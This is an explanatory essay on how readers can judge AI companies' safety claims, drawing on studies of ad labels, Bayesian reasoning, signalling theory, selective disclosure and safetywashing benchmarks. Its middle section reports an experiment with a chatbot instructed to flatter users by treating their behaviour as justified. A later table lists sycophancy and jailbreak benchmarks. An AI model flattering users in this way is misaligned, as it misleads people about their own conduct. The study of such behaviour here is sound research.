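*The Future of Energy*, a 2025 paper named after the advertisement, reports an experiment by Michelle Amazeen, who also led the one with the banking article, and her colleagues. They divided 1,045 US adults into five groups. One group saw neither the advertisement nor a warning. The other four saw the advertisement in a simulated social media feed, with or without the label "Paid Post by ExxonMobil" and with or without a forewarning. Forewarning, or inoculation, means telling people before they see a message how it may mislead them. Here it was an invented post attributed to António Guterres, the UN secretary-general.

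The label more than doubled the likelihood that participants recognised the advertisement. But according to Gold, who wrote about the study for the university, people who saw the label were just as likely as those who didn't to agree that "companies like ExxonMobil are investing heavily in becoming more environmentally friendly". Forewarned people were less likely to agree with the advertisement's claims, but still more likely than people who had never seen it, so the forewarning removed only part of the advertisement's effect.

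Amazeen's explanation is that the label helped people to recognise advertising but not to see that the material was biased. This agrees with the path model, in which recognition alone has little effect.

Inattention could also account for much of the result, because most participants failed to recognise the advertisement even when it had a label. Suppose the label raised recognition from 10% to 25%, and everyone it alerted lowered their agreement by half a standard deviation. Average agreement would fall by only 0.075 standard deviations. With about 420 people who saw the label and 420 who didn't, the margin of error is roughly 0.14, so the experiment would probably have missed a considerable discount among the few people who noticed. The experiment shows that this label failed to protect readers as a group, but not how people respond once they have read and understood it.

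Agreement is also an imperfect measure of being misled. ExxonMobil was spending money on algae, and most people who hadn't seen the advertisement didn't know that. A careful reader could have learned it from the advertisement and agreed for that reason. Whether that reader was wrong depends on how much spending counts as investing "heavily". The same problem would arise with a statement that OpenAI is investing heavily in teenagers' safety.

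Other experiments also support forewarning. Weitzl, Seiffert-Brockmann and Einwiller (2020), in *Investigating the effects of sponsorship and forewarning disclosures on recipients' reactance*, tested sponsored articles on newspaper websites and concluded that a "Sponsored" label might not be enough to alert readers. The label had a stronger effect on distrust when instructions beforehand had prompted readers to think about persuasion, or when readers already knew more about the media. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* describes a related method for climate change coverage that presents contrarian scientists alongside mainstream ones. People who first read how the tobacco industry had used the same false balance to confuse the public could recognise the technique in the climate coverage, which then influenced them less.

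It is unclear how specific a forewarning has to be. Gold describes the invented Guterres post as a reminder to be wary of misinformation online, but Boston University describes it as an explanation of how energy companies use native advertising. If the more specific description is right, participants had just read a warning about the industry whose advertisement they were about to see. A parent who sees an influencer's post about a chatbot won't have just read a similar warning.

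Forewarning may also lower belief in claims that are true. All four groups that saw an advertisement saw the same misleading one, so the experiment can't show whether forewarning improved readers' judgement or made them more suspicious of advertisements in general. Testing this would require a second advertisement with accurate claims, which forewarned readers would still believe if their judgement had improved.

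### Warning labels on a flattering chatbot

People can also trust a source less and still be influenced by it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Researchers call such flattering agreement "sycophancy".

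The groups differed only in the banner above the chat. The first group had no banner, and the second had one that only identified the chatbot as AI. The third group's banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users "even when you are wrong". The fourth group's banner added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

Identifying the chatbot as AI made no measurable difference. The two warnings about flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations. People also found it slightly less objective and were less inclined to use it again. But they remained about as sure they had been in the right, and about as willing to apologise and make amends.

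The paper's title slightly overstates the results. The warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, roughly half the drop in moral trust. The margins of error allow for a drop of about 0.2, so Ibrahim and colleagues can't rule out an effect of 0.15, which they had chosen in advance as the smallest of interest. The evidence of no effect is stronger for willingness to make amends, at least with the longest warning. Everyone in the experiment talked to the flattering chatbot, so the results also don't show how much it had influenced them before any effect of the warnings.

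Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling the warnings did not change. They also suggest that people believe flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. A safety claim is about a product, so in principle it is easier to set aside than praise for one's own conduct, and in that respect it is closer to the ExxonMobil advertisement. But advertising that reassures anxious parents also appeals to feelings. A mother who watches another mother say that her children are safe on an app may remember that the video is an advertisement and still feel relieved.

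### What readers remember later

A discount is useful only if it lasts until the reader makes a decision, which may be weeks after they see the advertisement. People often remember a claim and forget where they saw it. Bell, Mieth and Buchner tested this with students in Düsseldorf (*Source memory for advertisements*, 2020).

In the first experiment, 122 students read 80 statements about invented brands. Half the statements were labelled "Advertisement" on a red background, and the other half carried the name of a supposedly independent testing foundation on a blue one. Both halves contained equal numbers of plausible and implausible statements. The students rated how credible each statement was, then spent about ten minutes memorising digits. In a surprise test, they saw the old statements mixed with 80 new ones. They rated the credibility of all 160, picked out the ones they had seen before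 and tried to recall the source of each.

Counting correct answers would exaggerate how much participants remembered, because someone who has forgotten a label can still guess it. Bell and colleagues therefore used a model that separates memory from guessing. If m is the probability of remembering the label on a statement one recognises, and g is the probability of guessing "advertisement" when one has forgotten the label, then the probability of correctly identifying an advertised statement is m + (1 − m)g. With m at .32 and g at .5, this is .66, so a person can be right about two-thirds of the time while remembering only about one label in three.

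The estimate of m for advertisements was .32 when the statement was plausible and .02, or almost no memory, when it was implausible. In a second experiment, with 111 students, m was .08 for both kinds of statement. The students remembered the testing foundation label somewhat better, but still forgot it more often than not.

Readers who had forgotten where a statement came from guessed from its content, attributing implausible statements to advertising and plausible ones to the foundation. One of the plausible statements was that a brand of glucose tablets "performed very well in a standardized comparative test", and one of the less plausible was that only one brand of cornflakes makes breakfast irresistible. Readers are therefore more likely to believe an advertisement written in the style of a test report when they first see it, and less likely to suspect later that the claim came from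 an advertisement. AI companies' safety claims could benefit from both effects because they often mention testing and expert advice.

On a scale from −3 to +3, the students at first rated the credibility of plausible statements at 0.66 with the advertising label and 1.37 with the foundation's. After the delay, the ratings were 0.64 and 0.91. The gap shrank by more than half because the ratings of the foundation's claims fell, while those of the advertised claims barely changed. Forgetting sources can thus hurt a company that pays for real independent testing more than it helps one that only advertises.

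The second experiment included statements with no label, and the students found them no more credible than the ones presented as advertising. They seem to have treated any claim about a product as advertising until they had a reason not to. If people read AI companies' claims the same way, a label can lower their trust very little, because they have already discounted most of what they read. This applies to bare statements about a brand. A sponsored article that looks like journalism gives readers a reason not to treat it as advertising, so a label can lower their trust more.

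Heavy advertising seems to make people more careful about sources. In *Coping with high advertising exposure*, Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2022) varied the proportion of statements that were advertisements. People remembered the sources better when the proportion was 75% than when it was 25%, although they recognised fewer of the statements. At 75%, they also guessed "advertising" more often when they had forgotten the source. People who see many AI advertisements might grow more suspicious in the same way, including of accurate reports from independent testers.

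The students in these experiments read 80 statements about unknown brands in a row. A parent who sees one striking post about ChatGPT would probably remember its source better than the students remembered theirs. But the parent may make a decision a month later instead of ten minutes later, and could have forgotten the source by then.

### How far the findings carry over to AI safety claims

No published experiment appears to have tested how people respond to an AI company's safety advertisements, with or without a label. The closest experiments test words and symbols attached to AI products.

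Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people in Germany and Austria fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a slogan such as "Listens. Thinks things through." The slogans had no effect on trust. The data were about six times more probable if slogans made no difference than if they made one, and the evidence of no effect was even stronger for acceptance of the products and intention to use them. A traffic-light symbol for trustworthiness had a very large effect, even though participants didn't know how products earned a green light. People rated products without a symbol about the same as those with a yellow light.

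None of the slogans made a safety claim. An AI company's statement that its chatbot is safe for teenagers comes from the seller, like a slogan, but gives a verdict on trustworthiness, like the traffic-light symbol. Pfeuffer's experiment can't show whether readers would treat the statement like a slogan or like the symbol.

Vague words of approval seem to affect people's general impression of a technology more than the judgements that matter for safety. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent, but it didn't change how people judged specific situations. According to the journal version, it also made no difference to whether people trusted the technology to serve their best interests.

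Learning that a company lied can lower people's opinion of it far more than an advertising label does. In *AI-washing*, participants knew both what a company claimed about its use of AI and what it actually did. Their attitudes toward a company that falsely denied using AI were almost a standard deviation lower than toward one that truthfully said it used none. Part of that gap may be dislike of AI, since only the first company used it. Falsely claiming to use AI caused no such drop. An exaggerated safety claim also overstates something good, but it hides a danger too, so it is hard to say which result would apply.

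Three differences limit how well the meta-analysis applies to AI safety claims. Most of its experiments measured how much people liked a brand, and few measured whether they believed a factual claim. The brands were often unfamiliar or invented, whereas many people already have firm opinions about OpenAI or about AI in general. And while people can check a claim about a snack's flavour by tasting it, using an AI product seldom corrects a false belief about its safety, so whatever belief survives the label may persist for years. The drop of 0.27 standard deviations is therefore a reasonable starting guess for AI safety claims, but it isn't a measurement of them.

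A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could make two versions of a real article about a chatbot's protections for teenagers, one with accurate claims and one with exaggerated ones. They would show people each version with an ad label, with a label and a forewarning, or with neither, and ask how likely each protection is to work. Asking again a month later would show whether any discount had lasted. An 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.27 standard deviations requires about 215 people in each group. Detecting a drop of 0.1 requires nearly 1,600, and a label that most readers overlook could easily have an effect that small.

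## Working out how much a safety claim should change your mind

People in these experiments trusted labelled advertising only slightly less than unlabelled advertising. Whether they should have discounted it more depends on how much an advertisement reveals about the product, which a buyer can estimate with a short calculation.

Suppose a school is considering a homework chatbot. It counts a chatbot as safe if fewer than one conversation in 100,000 produces a dangerous answer. Going by similar products, it puts the chance that this one is safe at 30%. Then it sees an advertisement in which the vendor says the chatbot is safe for teenagers. (The school, the vendor and all their numbers are fictional.)

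### The likelihood ratio

The school has to estimate how often vendors of safe chatbots would run this advertisement, and how often vendors of unsafe ones would. Suppose 95% of vendors with safe chatbots would run it, and 85% of vendors with unsafe ones. If the school's starting estimate is 30%, then 300 of 1,000 vendors like this one have a safe product, and 285 of them advertise it as safe. The other 700 have an unsafe product, and 595 of them also advertise it as safe. The claim is therefore true for 285 of the 880 vendors who make it, so the school's estimate should rise from 30% to 32%.

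A likelihood ratio gives the same answer faster. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, which here is 95/85, or 1.12. The rule for using it, Bayes' theorem, works with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 30% chance is odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying those odds by the ratio of 1.12 gives 0.48, which converts back to a chance of 0.48/1.48, or 32%. A ratio of 1 would leave the chance at 30%, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such evidence "neutral".

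Suppose an independent laboratory tests the chatbot and it passes. If 90% of safe products and 20% of unsafe ones pass this test, the ratio is 4.5, and the pass on its own raises the probability that the chatbot is safe from 30% to 66%.

Even if the laboratory and the vendor both say "safe for teenagers", the laboratory's claim should raise the school's confidence that the product is safe by 36 percentage points, and the vendor's by only two. The school should therefore discount nearly all of the vendor's claim. It shouldn't treat the advertisement as a sign of danger, because that would make sense only if unsafe vendors were more likely than safe ones to run it.

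The 85% is the least certain number in this calculation, because nobody has counted how many unsafe vendors advertise safety. If the true figure is 90%, the advertisement raises the school's estimate to 31%, and if it is 60%, to 40%. For the advertisement to raise the estimate to 50%, only about 41% of unsafe vendors could run it, which seems low. The starting estimate matters less for judging the advertisement, because a ratio of 1.12 can't add more than three percentage points to any starting estimate.

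A common mistake is to count the same evidence again each time you hear it. A school might read about the laboratory test on the vendor's website and then hear about it from an influencer. If it counts the test twice, its confidence in the claim rises from 30% to 90%.

### Why the vendor's words are worth so little

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker can make it just as easily whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed speaker and a listener whose decision affects them both. They found that the speaker in effect reports only a range within which the truth lies. The further apart the speaker's and listener's interests are, the less the speaker can credibly communicate.

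To see why, suppose that chatbots have safety scores from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and that each vendor wants the school to believe its score is 10 points higher than it is. Exact scores would be useless to the school, because vendors would add 10 points, the school would subtract them, and vendors would then add more. But the school can still rely on two vaguer messages, "below 30" and "above 30", which it takes to mean about 15 and about 65. A vendor with a score of 25 would like the school to believe 35, which is nearer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully chooses "below 30". A vendor with a score of 35 would like the school to believe 45, which is nearer to 65, so it truthfully chooses "above 30". If vendors want to add 25 points or more, the school can't rely on even these two messages.

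A vendor that wants as many customers as possible is well past that point, since it wants every school to believe its score is perfect. If lying carried no penalty, its claim would have a likelihood ratio of 1. In the example, though, some unsafe vendors don't make the claim because they fear a regulator or a lawsuit. Real advertising therefore falls between two kinds of model. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of the theory into these two kinds: cheap talk, and models in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie.

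A vendor's claim deserves more belief when making it means giving up sales. Few vendors would tell the school that their chatbot is unsuitable for children under 13 without a reason.

### Costly signals

A safe company can also set itself apart by doing something that would be harder or more expensive for an unsafe company. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which applies it to education. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but if studying is easier for able people, they will be more willing to get a degree. The degree is then evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful. The lecture notes *Signaling and Screening* (2009) state the condition as a cost that is "negatively correlated with productivity".

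In the school's case, the vendor might sign a contract to pay $1 million for every confirmed case of serious harm. A safe vendor expects one case in five years, which costs $200,000 a year on average. An unsafe one expects ten cases a year, or $10 million. If the contract brings in $2 million a year in extra profit, only the safe vendor gains by offering it. Real vendors would be less predictable, so suppose 60% of safe ones and 5% of unsafe ones sign. A safe vendor is then 12 times as likely to sign as an unsafe one, and a signature raises the probability that the vendor is safe from 30% to 84%.

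Expense alone doesn't make a signal. A $10 million commercial costs a safe and an unsafe company the same amount.

A costly signal also shows only what the company believes. A vendor that wrongly thinks its chatbot is safe will sign the contract as readily as one that is right. This matters more for AI than for degrees, because an AI company may not learn how its product fails until millions of people have used it.

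### Can a large advertising budget signal safety?

The economist Phillip Nelson argued in 1974 that expensive advertising is informative even though it costs every company the same. *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) turned his argument into a formal model. The argument applies to qualities that buyers discover through use. *Dissipative Advertising Signals Quality even without Repeat Purchases* (Linnemer, 2008) compares such advertising to "burning money in public". Hiring a celebrity gives buyers no direct information about the product, but only a company that expects customers to come back can earn back the fee.

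Suppose a $10 million campaign attracts a million customers, each worth $6 in profit a year. If the product is good, 80% of them stay for a second year, and the company makes $10.8 million over the two years before paying for the campaign. If the product is bad, 10% stay and it makes $6.6 million. Only a company with a good product earns back the $10 million, so buyers who see the campaign can reasonably infer that the product is good.

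The evidence from ordinary products is mixed but gives the theory some support. Linnemer notes that older studies supported it only partly, while three later ones, on cars, compact disc players and prescription drugs, found patterns that fit it. In the drug study, companies were more likely to advertise newer and better drugs.

Safety is largely a credence quality, meaning that buyers can't judge it even after use, so a safer company may earn little more from advertising than a more dangerous one. In the earlier comparison of two chatbots, one was ten times as dangerous as the other, and about 97% and 99.7% of their users got through a year without a dangerous answer. If only users who receive a dangerous answer leave, the campaign earns the more dangerous chatbot's maker $11.82 million and the safer one's $11.98 million, before the cost of the campaign. Both would profit from a $10 million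 campaign. Only a campaign costing between those two amounts, which are about $160,000 apart, would be profitable for the safer company alone. If safety work costs the safer company 20 cents per user per year, its rival earns more from each new customer and can outspend it.

The argument regains some strength if news of a single failure drives away customers who never saw a dangerous answer themselves. The company then risks losing future sales, much as it would with an ordinary product.

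Theorists have reached similar conclusions. *When Is Advertising a Signal of Product Quality?* (Horstmann and MacDonald, 1994) models products whose quality buyers can judge only imperfectly, even after using them. In the model, neither price nor advertising signals the quality of a newly introduced product, though advertising can be an imperfect signal of quality for an established one. Most AI products change so often that buyers might reasonably treat them as new.

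Linnemer does find a way for advertising to signal quality without repeat purchases, and says that this type of model covers credence goods. Worse companies can imitate better ones more easily in such a model, because profit depends on what buyers believe about quality rather than on actual quality. But if production costs vary as well as quality, buyers can work out quality from price and advertising spending together. They would need to observe both and know roughly how costs and quality vary, which would be hard for a parent choosing a chatbot. Better companies also spend everything they gain from their quality on signalling it, so they make no more profit than the worst company with the same costs.

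Heavy advertising may even be a sign of lower quality. *Look How Little I'm Advertising!* (Bagwell and Overgaard, 2005) models a market without repeat purchases in which advertising directly increases demand, and shows that a modest budget can signal high quality there. To judge safety from the size of a campaign, a buyer would first have to know which model applied.

Hospitals are a good test case because patients can seldom judge the quality of their care. *Characterization of US Hospital Advertising and Association With Hospital Performance, 2008-2016* (Ndumele, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) examined an average of 4,569 hospitals a year. About half advertised substantially at some point, spending $3.39 billion in all. The study compared advertising with public quality measures for 2016, adjusting for hospital size, income and region.

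| Measure in 2016 | Hospitals that did not advertise | Hospitals that advertised |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, out of 5 stars | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Patient experience, out of 5 stars | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Mortality | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Readmission | 15.5% | 15.6% |

All four differences could easily be due to chance. In 49% of regions, the hospitals that advertised had lower average mortality than those that didn't, so a patient who picked a hospital because it advertised would have done about as well picking one at random.

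One result favours the signalling theory. Among hospitals that advertised, mortality was 12.7% in the third that spent least and 11.2% in the third that spent most, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the other three measures showed no such pattern. The biggest spenders were also far more likely to be major teaching hospitals (23% against 6%), and the adjustment didn't account for this, so the lower mortality may have little to do with advertising.

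The study measured spending on advertisements, not their content, so it can't give a likelihood ratio for a specific safety claim. It does suggest that the mere fact of advertising has a ratio close to 1 for a quality buyers can't see. AI companies might differ, but their buyers have even less information than hospital patients, who can check public mortality figures.

### When a company publishes only the good results

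A genuine pass from an independent laboratory can also mislead. Suppose the vendor commissioned five independent tests and published a single pass without mentioning the others. A safe product is almost certain to pass at least one test, but an unsafe one also has a 67% chance of doing so, because its probability of failing all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The ratio therefore falls from 4.5 to 1.49, and the school's estimate should rise to only 39%, not 66%.

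| Tests the vendor ran | Chance that an unsafe product passes at least one | School's estimate after seeing one published pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 66% |
| 2 | 36% | 54% |
| 3 | 49% | 47% |
| 5 | 67% | 39% |
| 10 | 89% | 32% |

If the published pass came from one of ten tests, it is no better evidence of safety than the advertisement, even though everything in the laboratory's report is true.

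An unsafe product passes one test in five on average, so its vendor could plausibly have four failures and one pass. If the school saw all five results, its estimate that the product is safe would drop below 0.1%. The 39% figure assumes that the tests fail independently. If all five share the same blind spot, the extra attempts help an unsafe vendor less, and the right figure is between 39% and 66%.

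The school usually won't know how many tests there were, but it can average over the possibilities. If it thinks one test and five tests are equally likely, a published pass should bring its estimate to 48%. The school could learn more by asking the vendor for the number of tests and all the results than by reading the published report closely.

Milgrom analyses the same behaviour with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal but not misreport them. In one version of the model, the salesman reports the most favourable data and withholds the rest. Buyers don't have to be fooled, since they can assume that whatever is missing is worse than what they saw.

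### What silence means

If honest disclosure is easy and buyers can check it, they can infer that a company that says nothing has something unfavorable to hide. Milgrom and another economist, Sanford Grossman, each published this argument in 1981.

Suppose five vendors have verified safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and each can publish its score for free. If all stay silent, the school assumes that each has the average score, 50. The vendors with 90 and 70 therefore do better by publishing. The remaining three average 30, so the vendor with 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the vendor with 30 publishes as well. Only the vendor with 10 stays silent, so the school can infer its score.

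Silence works the same way in the main example. If every vendor has taken the laboratory test once and publishes any pass, a vendor that publishes no result has failed. Since 10% of safe products and 80% of unsafe ones fail, the estimated chance that the vendor's product is safe falls from 30% to 5%.

The inference is much weaker if the school isn't sure that a test took place. If half of all vendors, safe and unsafe alike, never took the test, silence lowers the estimate only to 21%. Milgrom's result holds only if buyers can tell that the seller is withholding something. Asking directly helps, because the school learns more from a vendor's refusal to share a result than from its failure to mention a test.

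Silence can also have innocent causes. A small company may not be able to afford the test, or publishing the details of a failure could show other people how to reproduce it. Much of AI also has no agreed measure of safety, and there a buyer can learn little from a missing score.

Buyers also have to infer bad news from silence, and many don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as theory predicts when sellers can get away with it. But many receivers weren't sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback, which chatbot users seldom get about safety. A VoxEU column on this research concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence".

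### The cost of discounting too much

The opposite mistake is to dismiss anything that a company pays to publicise. This makes little difference if the company has only a slogan, since the school stays at 30% when it should be at 32%. But ignoring the independent test because the vendor quoted it in an advertisement leaves the school at 30% when it should be at 66%. Of the 300 safe products in the group of 1,000, 270 pass the test, and a school that disregards every pass can't tell them from the rest.

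Advertising can help people find things they want. *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?* (Sahni and Zhang, 2020) analysed an experiment in which a search engine made advertisements less prominent for some of its 3.3 million US users. The users' behaviour suggested that they preferred the version with more advertising. Newer websites were more likely to advertise, so people who skip every sponsored result may miss them. But visitors can judge a website within seconds of clicking, so the finding is better evidence for paying attention to advertisements than for believing safety claims.

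Too much distrust also reduces the reward for being safe. Suppose extra safety work would cost the chatbot's vendor $2 million and raise its chance of passing the laboratory test from 20% to 90%. If a pass is worth $5 million in profit, the work brings in $3.5 million on average, which is more than it costs. If schools' suspicion lowers the value of a pass to $2.5 million, the work brings in only $1.75 million on average, and a vendor that cares only about profit won't do it.

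## Turning a safety claim into one that can be tested

A laboratory can't test whether a chatbot is "safe for teenagers" until someone decides what would count as a failure. The school in the last example defines "safe" as fewer than one dangerous answer in 100,000 conversations, but the vendor never agreed to that definition and may have meant something else.

A laboratory could test a version such as "In September 2026, with teen settings on, version 4.2 gave instructions for self-harm in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations with users aged 13 to 17." It includes a product version, a kind of harm, a condition of use, a rate and a date.

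A true safety claim can mislead if it leaves out the chatbot's version, the test date, the type of harm, the test conditions or the unit of the failure rate. Companies often change their chatbots, so a result for version 4.1 in March may not hold for version 4.2 in September. A chatbot that never gives instructions for self-harm may still encourage an eating disorder. A chatbot might also fail in 1 of 100,000 ordinary conversations but in 1 of 20 when a tester is trying to make it fail, and the company can quote whichever number it prefers. The same failure rate can sound much worse in a different unit. If each pupil has 300 conversations a year, one failure in 100,000 conversations affects about one pupil in 330 each year.

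The school can write such a sentence itself and ask the vendor to confirm or correct it. If the vendor replies that it can only promise 1 in 10,000, the school has learned more than it did from the slogan. A journalist has to be more careful, because a company can reasonably object that it never made the rewritten claim. To be fair, the journalist should also print the company's own words and ask which details of the rewritten claim it accepts.

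### Four kinds of claim

Some claims are praise too vague to test. Two examples are "Safety is a key part of the experience", from the April article about ChatGPT, and the influencer's statement that Instagram's Teen Accounts were "providing maximum protection". Nobody can show that these are false, because they would fit almost any product. It helps to ask the company what evidence would make it withdraw such a claim.

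Claims about effort describe the time, money or staff a company has devoted to safety. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it worked for more than six months to make GPT-4 safer before releasing it. An auditor could check that from the company's records. But six months of work might mean that the company was thorough or that the model was hard to fix, and either way a reader doesn't learn how often GPT-4 still failed.

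A claim about process describes a step the company takes, such as testing each model before release or sending safety decisions to a committee. This is more useful than a claim about effort because a good process can stop a bad product, though that depends on what happens after a failed test. OpenAI described its Safety and Security Committee as "responsible for making recommendations", so a buyer might ask who can overrule the committee and whether its advice has ever delayed a release.

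Only claims about results describe what happens to users. Examples are the rewritten sentence about self-harm and a promise that a parent can block the app after 10 p.m. But these claims aren't always the best evidence. For disasters that have never happened, such as a chatbot helping someone build a biological weapon, there is no record from which to calculate a rate, so a buyer has to rely on claims about process and on tests of what the model can do.

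Advertisements often mix the four. In "We work with leading experts to keep your family safe", the first half is a claim about process, which the company could support with names and dates. The second half is praise, and evidence that the company works with experts doesn't support it.

### What companies mean by "safety"

Companies use the word "safety" in several senses, sometimes in the same document. To study this, De and colleagues searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "safety", "harm" and "trust", and collected 25 documents from the top results for each company. Of the 75, 38 were updates such as blog posts about new policies, 28 were opinion pieces and nine were help or research pages. They stopped collecting in July 2025 and left out marketing pages.

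The researchers used critical discourse analysis, which examines how wording gives some people authority and others responsibility. Two of them read samples and agreed on a set of codes, or labels for recurring topics and ways of arguing. One then applied the codes to all 75 documents, and the team looked for patterns.

In some passages, the companies described safety as a duty they shared with users, governments and civil society. In others, they described it as internal governance, such as a committee or a policy on catastrophic risks, or as a continuing process of testing a model, releasing it gradually and correcting what goes wrong. The harms they discussed ranged from biased answers to bioweapons. De and colleagues found that the companies wrote at length about their responsibilities for the future but left it unclear who would answer for harm that had already occurred.

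The evidence that would count against a safety claim depends on which of these meanings it uses. If safety is a shared duty, the company can attribute part of a failure to the teenager or the parents. If it is a continuing process, the company can treat each failure as a lesson for the next version, and no number of failures would prove the claim false. OpenAI is right that there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and gradual release may be the sensible response to it. But a parent choosing a product today needs a claim about the version on sale.

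De and colleagues interpreted the documents but didn't count how often each meaning of safety appeared, so their study can't show which is most common. They also began from the view that companies use language to exercise power. A reader who doesn't share that view might find it natural for a privacy page and a bioweapons policy to treat safety differently. The study left out marketing, so it can't show whether advertisements are vaguer than these documents, although that seems likely.

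### Safety scores that tracked general ability

Companies often support a claim about results with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring AI models. A high score on a "safety" benchmark may reflect little more than the model's skill at answering questions. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how common this was.

They first gave each model a score for general ability, using 12 benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. To calculate it, they rescaled the results so that each benchmark had an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to weight the 12 results so that their sum varied as much as possible from model to model. This sum was the model's ability score. Among the 26 chat models in the main analysis, it captured about 71% of the variation in results.

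They then compared the order of the models on ability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Two models' ranks differ by one, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or .9. A ρ of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer.

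| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising advanced AI | .888 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | .822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | .812 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | .787 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | .332 |
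| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −.314 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −.499 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −.668 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −.875 |

The ability benchmarks had an average correlation of .675 with one another, and the first four benchmarks in the table correlated at least that strongly with general ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem. More capable models did worse on the last few benchmarks in the table. A company with a new, more capable model could therefore truthfully advertise progress on misconceptions even though the model had become more flattering and more knowledgeable about weapons.

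Two measures of the same property can give very different results. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One measure of calibration, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only .201 with accuracy. The Brier score had a correlation of .955 because it combines calibration with accuracy. If a model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, its calibration is perfect, but the accuracy part of its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. For a model that is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time, that part is 0.0475. Lower scores are better, so the second model looks better calibrated on the Brier score even though both are perfectly calibrated.

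A benchmark's name may not show whether its scores track a model's general ability. BBQ, a test for social bias, has some questions with too little information to answer and others with a clear answer. It includes the clear questions only for comparison, and scores on them had a correlation of .768 with general ability. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported those scores as a safety measure, according to Ren and colleagues.

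The exact figures are out of date. They describe models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and there are now far more capable ones. Ren and colleagues advised repeating the analysis as training methods change. The sample was also small, at 26 models, so a measured correlation of .3 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.1 to .6.

A safety score that correlates highly with general ability can still be useful to a buyer. A chatbot that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for pupils, whether the improvement came from safety research or from a larger model. A company misleads buyers when it presents the score as the result of special safety work, or as a sign that unrelated dangers have fallen too. A journalist can check the first claim by asking how the product compares with others of similar general ability.

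GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had a correlation of .777 with models' ability in the 2024 study. Epoch AI, a research group, ran GPQA itself on models from 2023 to 2025 and found that most developers' reported scores closely matched its own, so the reported scores are mostly accurate. But people often use them to support inflated claims about AI's reasoning ability, according to *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025). This guide for policymakers recommends asking what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match.

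### From a test result to the word "safe"

Companies also test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A company that wants to call its model safe based on such a test needs to argue that the model scored, for example, 40%, that a dangerous model would score at least 60%, and that the model therefore isn't dangerous.

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) argued that company reports in 2025 usually left out the middle step. Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, examined reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI gave its o3 model four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was close to its ceiling, and on the other three the model matched or beat human experts. OpenAI still concluded that o3 fell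 short of its high-risk threshold, but didn't explain what result would have crossed it.

OpenAI may have had a good reason, since a model can answer questions about laboratory work without being much help to a novice in the lab. But readers can't assess a reason the company doesn't give, and the results alone pointed to the opposite conclusion.

The other reports had similar gaps. DeepMind shared results from six multiple-choice tests of whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could help with weapons, but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant. DeepMind didn't state a threshold for its cyberattack tests either, though Stein-Perlman accepted that those scores were low enough to suggest safety.

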